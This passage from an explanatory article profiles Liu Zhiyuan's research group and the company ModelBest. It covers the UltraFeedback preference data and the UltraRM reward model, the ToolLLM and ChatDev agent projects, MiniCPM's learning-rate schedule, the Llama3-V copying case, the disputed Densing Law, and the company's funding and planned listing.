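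GPT-4 then scored the 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty (whether an answer admits uncertainty) and helpfulness. It received the four answers to each prompt together, with a written description of each score, and had to explain its scores. In a separate step, it wrote a critique of each answer. The scores and critiques came to more than a million pieces of feedback.

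Averaging each answer's scores allows the answers to be compared in pairs. An answer with scores of 5, 4, 5 and 4 averages 4.5 and beats one with 3, 3, 4 and 2, which averages 3. Four answers per prompt make six pairs, or 383,802 pairs across all the prompts. The dataset has 340,025 pairs, probably because it leaves out ties.

Cui and colleagues used these pairs, together with older public data, to train a reward model called UltraRM, which gives any answer a single number $r$. They followed Meta's method for Llama 2. In its basic form, the training tries to make this quantity small:

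$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}})$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the better answer scores 2 and the worse one scores 1, the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is about 1.31, and training corrects the model more strongly.

UltraRM's choice between answers matched people's preferences 71.0 per cent of the time on average across four sets of human judgements, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A version trained only on UltraFeedback averaged 66.8 per cent, and the best competing open model with scores on all four sets averaged 60.1 per cent.

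The researchers used UltraRM to improve UltraLM, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters. In the simplest method, UltraLM wrote several answers and they kept the one UltraRM scored highest. Choosing from 16 answers raised UltraLM's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 76.5 to 91.5 per cent. They also trained UltraLM by reinforcement learning, adjusting it over 80 rounds towards answers that UltraRM scored highly. This raised its average win rate on three tests from 52.9 to 69.7 per cent, just above the 67.7 per cent of a Llama 2 model five times its size. UltraLM still trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, in mathematics and code.

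GPT-4 may pass on its own errors and biases. It also judged the three tests, so a model that had learned its preferences would score well whether or not people liked the answers. To check GPT-4's judgments against people's, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4's judgments matched each student's about 60 per cent of the time, and the students agreed with one another 55 to 58 per cent of the time. On the 266 test pairs where at least two students agreed, the researchers compared the trained model's win rates under different judges.

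| Judge | AlpacaEval (%) | Evol-Instruct (%) | UltraChat (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 | 67.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.1 | 59.6 | 73.5 | 76.1 |
| Students' majority | 78.5 | 68.1 | 46.3 | 64.3 |

GPT-4's average is close to the students' partly because their differences cancel out. GPT-4 was 11 points harsher on Evol-Instruct and nearly 15 points more generous on UltraChat. On reasoning questions, an expert worked out the correct answers, which matched the students' verdicts more closely than they matched GPT-4's. The comparison is therefore evidence that GPT-4's judgements are not arbitrary, but it does not rule out bias. The researchers acknowledged that language models can favour an answer for its position, length or style. They had not deliberately added conversations about safety, and warned that hostile prompts could still lead the trained models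 to give toxic answers.

In 2024 OpenBMB released a newer reward model, Eurus-RM-7B. Developers have since moved much of this training for mathematics and code to automatic checks, in which a program tests whether the final answer is correct or the code works. DeepSeek's R1 made the approach widely known in January 2025. Automatic checks avoid the judge's biases, but a program can't check the answers to many requests, such as one for a tactful letter.

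### First work on agents

In the same year, the group began working on agents, programs in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text. *ToolLLM* (2023) taught open models to use online services such as weather forecasts through their APIs, interfaces that let one program call another. The researchers collected 16,464 real APIs and had ChatGPT write requests that needed one or more of them. They recorded 469,585 real calls along with the services' responses, which some earlier datasets had left out. They then trained Meta's LLaMA on the resulting data and added a search program that suggests suitable APIs, so users do not have to choose them by hand.

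*ChatDev* (2023) divided software development among several agents with roles in an imaginary company, such as chief executive, programmer and tester. The agents designed, wrote and tested a program by talking to one another. To reduce errors, an agent could ask for missing details before answering.

Both projects are now mainly starting points for later work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes ToolLLM's dataset, ToolBench, and notes that a later method, EasyTool, builds on it with clearer tool instructions. *Think-on-Process* (2024) extended ChatDev by generating a development process for each task. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) cites ChatDev alongside SWE-agent and OpenHands, later systems in which agents work directly with code files and tools. ModelBest has its own successor, AgentVerse, a system of cooperating agents.

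## Small models, the density law and ModelBest's planned listing, 2024–2026

In 2021 Liu's group built a model with 198 billion parameters. ModelBest's MiniCPM, released in February 2024, had 2.4 billion, and the company has since built its business on models small enough to run on a device. 财新网 calls it an on-device model company in *端侧模型企业面壁智能启动IPO辅导 最新估值超200亿元* (2026), a news report on its plans to go public.

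At two bytes per parameter, the 198-billion-parameter model takes up 396 gigabytes of memory, while the small one takes up 4.8 gigabytes, which a good phone can hold. 郑 (2026), in *面壁智能启动IPO辅导*, sets out the commercial case for running models locally. Phone makers first relied on models in data centres, but they are now building AI into search, voice assistants and other functions that people use all day. Sending every request to a data centre is slow and expensive, raises privacy concerns, and fails where the network is weak. Many phone makers therefore use a local model for some requests and a data centre for the difficult ones.

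Liu has also cited China's limited computing power as a reason to build small models. Developers who can't get enough advanced chips gain more from a model that does the same work with fewer parameters. This argument is stronger for running models than for training them, because developers often train small models on far more text to make up for their size.

### MiniCPM

Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) reported in *MiniCPM* that their small models outperformed larger ones. They credited Liu, Xu Han and Ning Ding with advising on the training, and Liu, Sun, Li Dahai and two others with providing resources. Liu's role was thus closer to leading a laboratory than to running the experiments.

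The paper's main contribution is a schedule for the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers commonly lowered the rate gradually over the whole run, so they had to decide in advance how long the run would be. The MiniCPM schedule, called warmup-stable-decay (WSD), has three stages. If $\eta$ is the highest rate and $s$ the current step, the rate is

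$$\text{WSD}(s) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{s}{W}\,\eta & \text{warm-up, up to step } W \\[4pt] \eta & \text{stable, up to step } T \\[2pt] f(s-T)\,\eta & \text{decay, after step } T \end{cases}$$

where $f$ falls from 1 towards 0. Most of the improvement that a falling rate brings comes in the short last stage. Developers can therefore keep a copy of the model from the stable stage and continue training it later on new text.

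WSD also reduces the computation needed to study how performance depends on the amount of training text. For example, six separate runs of 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 60 units of text would use 175 units in total. With WSD, researchers can do one long stable run and branch off a short decay stage for each length. If decay takes up a tenth of each run, the stable run uses 54 units and the decay stages use 17.5, for a total of 71.5.

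The 2024 family also included a version trained on preference data, one for long inputs and one that uses a mixture of experts. Later models in the series handle images and sound. In July 2026, ModelBest released a text model called MiniCPM5-2B and a model that controls robots, according to 杨. The company now has models for hardware ranging from phones that cost about 1,000 yuan to personal computers and cars.

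### The Llama3-V case

In late May 2024, a small student team, including two Stanford undergraduates, released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. They claimed it came close to the best commercial models and cost less than $500 to train. Other developers soon noticed that its structure and code closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which OpenBMB had released earlier that month.

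The strongest evidence came from the Tsinghua bamboo slips, a collection of ancient Chinese texts. ModelBest's researchers had trained their model to recognise characters from the slips using images they had not published. Llama3-V could also recognise the characters, and it made similar mistakes. 财新网 reported on 5 June 2024 that the students who had promoted Llama3-V had apologised to ModelBest. Anyone could download the MiniCPM model, so the offence was presenting it as original work.

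### Capability density

MiniCPM's developers wanted to show that a small model could be good for its size, which ordinary test scores don't measure. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, proposed a measure called capability density. It compares a model $M$ with a family of reference models that differ in size:

$$\rho(M) = \frac{\hat{N}(S_M)}{N_M}$$

Here $N_M$ is the model's number of parameters, and $\hat{N}(S_M)$ is the number a reference model would need to reach the same test score $S_M$. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model would has a density of 3.

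To find the effective size $\hat{N}$, the researchers trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, on the training text of MiniCPM-3-4B. They then measured each model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the test questions, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The loss depends on the number of parameters $N$ and the amount of training text $D$:

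$$\mathcal{L} = aN^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\beta}$$

Most of these models were too small to do better than random guessing on the tests, so the researchers could not use them to work out how loss relates to scores. They instead fitted an S-shaped curve to results from larger, well-trained MiniCPM-3 models and unfinished versions of them. With both curves, they could convert any model's score to a loss, and that loss to an effective size. They fixed $D$ at one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

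The five tests covered general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Among the 29 open models, Meta's first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Google's Gemma-2-9B and ModelBest's MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. Llama-3.1-405B was among the strongest open models but not the densest.

The "Densing Law" describes the densest model available at each date. The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of its density:

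$$\ln \rho_{\max} = At + B$$

With $t$ in days, $A$ was about 0.0073, so density doubles every $\ln 2 / 0.0073 \approx 95$ days. The headline figure of 3.3 months comes from rounding $A$ to 0.007. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version as its cover article in November 2025. That version includes 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

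At that rate, density grows by a factor of $2^{12/3.5} \approx 10.8$ in a year. If a model needs 8 billion parameters to reach a certain score today, a model released a year later should need only about 0.74 billion to match it. Liu had earlier put the doubling time at eight months, which would make the figure about 2.8 billion.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Parameters needed a year later to match 8 billion |
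|---|---|---|---|
| Liu's earlier estimate | 8 months | 2.8 times | 2.8 billion |
| Preprint, December 2024 | 3.3 months | 12.4 times | 0.64 billion |
| Journal article, November 2025 | 3.5 months | 10.8 times | 0.74 billion |

Sources differ on who deserves credit for the law. Tsinghua's article credits Sun's team in its headline and lists Chaojun Xiao as first author, with Han, Liu and Sun as corresponding authors. 中国基金报's *知名AI独角兽面壁智能，启动IPO* (2026) credits ModelBest alone, while 智东西 credits the company and a Tsinghua team. The preprint supports shared credit, since it lists five of its ten authors under Tsinghua and five under ModelBest. Liu is listed only under Tsinghua, although he is also ModelBest's chief scientist.

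### Does the law hold?

Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that the growth rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models. Where possible, they used scores that developers had published for their own models. The training data for some of those models probably included test questions, which would make the models look denser than they are. Because the law follows the densest model at each date, a few inflated scores can raise the whole line.

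To limit the problem, the researchers excluded models further trained on instructions and answers, since that data can resemble the tests. They acknowledged that many developers now include such data in the first stage of training, and planned to use newly written tests. The similar rate in the larger 2025 sample is some evidence that the trend doesn't depend on a handful of models, although newer models may also have seen the tests.

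Another weakness is the small size of the reference models. The largest had 0.8 billion parameters, so estimating an effective size of 12 billion means extending the curve from size to loss fifteen times beyond it. The researchers fitted a separate curve, from loss to score, using models below 4 billion parameters, and it predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions of parameters well. But this check doesn't cover the curve from size to loss.

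Density also doesn't account for the computation used in training. Xiao and colleagues attributed much of the growth in density to more and better training text. The first Llama was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, so training a model of the same size took nearly eleven times as much computation. A developer can therefore raise a model's density just by training it for longer.

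Small models may also learn from the outputs of larger ones, a technique called distillation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study of progress in AI, excluded distilled models from its analysis of training computation because the larger model's computation could distort the results. Gemma-2-9B, one of the two densest models in the preprint, was distilled from a 27-billion-parameter model. Its density therefore depended partly on a large model that the calculation leaves out. Most of the other compressed models in the preprint were less dense than the originals, so distillation alone doesn't explain the trend.

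These objections matter less for a phone or car maker, which pays to run the model many times but usually not to train it, so the parameter count is a reasonable guide to its costs. They matter more if the law is taken as a measure of scientific progress, because some of the gain comes from spending more on training.

Drawing on a test reported in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li of the start-up Pine AI argued that better training can make reasoning more compact but can't do the same for isolated facts. A model can't work out the year an obscure university was founded, for example, so it has to store the date. Earlier research had estimated that models store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

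Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity and used them to compare 100 open models with known release dates. If the Densing Law applied to facts, accuracy at a given size would have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month. Li measured a rise of 0.13 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and concluded that the result falsified the law for factual knowledge.

Li later said that an AI agent had helped produce the paper, code and data in about four days, without outside review. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) reran the analysis, judged 131 of the questions ambiguous or wrong, and rejected Li's size estimates for commercial models. The finding on facts held up in every check they made. They concluded that the law fails on Li's questions but that this does not refute it in general, since its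 authors did not intend it to cover recall of obscure facts.

Benjamin and Lawrence nevertheless called the Densing Law itself "very suspect". They criticised its tiny in-house reference models, uncontrolled differences between models and questionable statistics, but did not set out the evidence. They also asked whether the trend might simply reflect more computation going into small models. The figures for Llama partly support this explanation.

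The finding on facts implies that a model with 0.74 billion parameters can store less than a tenth as many facts as one with 8 billion, however well it reasons. It can look up missing facts, but only with a connection or a local store of documents. This weakens the case for small on-device models in places with poor networks, at least for questions about obscure facts.

Nobody can be sure how long the trend will last. Xiao and colleagues expected it to continue for "a considerable period" as long as companies kept investing, and perhaps to speed up if AI began to do research itself. But after two years at the 2025 rate, a model with about 69 million parameters would match the 8-billion-parameter model, despite being smaller than some of the reference models that could barely answer the test questions. The published measurements end in April 2025, so they don't show whether the rate has held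 since.

### Liu's public views

In a December 2025 interview, Liu said that the Densing Law is a product of investment, not a law of nature, and that density would stop growing if companies stopped spending on better data and methods. He also said that a model has only three to six months to earn back its cost before a better one replaces it. The preprint includes a similar warning to developers that a cheaper model of equal ability will probably appear within about three months.

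Under the density law, a rival could match ModelBest's own latest model at half the size within one doubling period, so the company needs either a steady run of new models or customers who will not switch easily.

At BAAI's conference in Beijing on 12 June 2026, Liu compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, in which machines replaced repetitive physical work and eventually made other machines. Liu argued that AI is now replacing repetitive mental work, and that AI creating AI will show the technology has reached an advanced stage. According to 每日经济新闻, Liu added that human agency should remain the outermost force behind this process.

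An Bo, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, was more cautious. He accepted that AI could improve itself but thought that weaker systems would struggle to do so without feedback from real users. Liu gave an example of such feedback when explaining Anthropic's success. The company had specialised in computer code, and users of its coding tool kept supplying data that helped improve the next model. Liu thought that other fields could copy this approach. ModelBest may find that harder than most companies would, because privacy is one of the main reasons to keep a model and its data on the device.

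Liu also told young researchers that real innovation usually goes against the consensus, and that something everyone agrees is worth doing may not be innovative.

In reports of the panel, Liu came closest to discussing AI safety or governance in his remark about human agency, but he did not explain how people should keep control once AI systems design their successors. 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026) shows that the subject was on the conference's agenda. In an opening talk, the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie called for mathematical proofs that programs meet their specifications. Liu's reported remarks have mostly concerned efficiency, research and industry, so they offer little basis for attributing a detailed position on safety to him.

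### Funding, ownership and the planned listing

ModelBest raised more than 5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, at a valuation above 20 billion yuan, or more than US$2.8 billion (Yu, 2026, *Edge AI becomes China's next battleground as ModelBest tops US$2.8 billion valuation*). The funding total may include a round that closed just after the half-year, since 智东西 counts one completed on 15 July. Investors include China Telecom, a Beijing government AI fund and Hubble, an investment arm of Huawei.

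ModelBest became a joint-stock company on 5 August, a step towards selling shares to the public (李, 2026, *200亿估值清华系独角兽加入AI上市潮 面壁智能启动IPO*). On 11 August it filed with the Beijing securities regulator to begin the coaching that Chinese companies must complete before applying to list, with CITIC Securities as its adviser. A person close to the company told 财新网 that ModelBest planned to list by the end of the year and that the price of its stock options had doubled.

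ModelBest may become the first large-model company to list in Shanghai under a rule for companies that are not yet profitable. In June 2026 the Shanghai Stock Exchange specified that large-model companies using this rule must have released at least one large model and have it in large-scale use. As evidence of such use, ModelBest can cite several cars from Changan, SAIC and Geely, and it expects hundreds of thousands of vehicles to carry its software in 2026. MiniCPM has also entered the supply chain for Samsung's flagship phones.

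Reports of the series' total downloads range from more than 38 million to more than 43 million. Either figure shows wide interest, but downloads are free and therefore a poor measure of income. Phone makers could also become competitors. Xiaomi, for example, is investing in its own MiMo models. 郑 quotes a forecast by Li Dahai, ModelBest's chief executive, that outside suppliers will eventually provide 70 per cent of on-device AI. Li bases the forecast on how carmakers buy self-driving technology, and he has an interest in that outcome.

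According to 中国基金报, Liu owns 6.7925 per cent of ModelBest, making him its third-largest shareholder, ahead of Li with 5.9151 per cent. The largest shareholder, a partnership called 北京清语启航科技中心, has 16.45 per cent, and nobody has a controlling stake. At a valuation of 20 billion yuan, Liu's shares are worth about 1.36 billion yuan on paper.

Liu therefore stands to gain if customers and investors accept that small models are catching up quickly. This doesn't make the Densing Law wrong, and other researchers can test it on the same open models. But ModelBest employees helped design the measure, the reference models were trained on text from the company's own training data, and one of the company's products scored near the top. An independent group could settle much of the doubt by repeating the measurement with different reference models and unpublished test questions.
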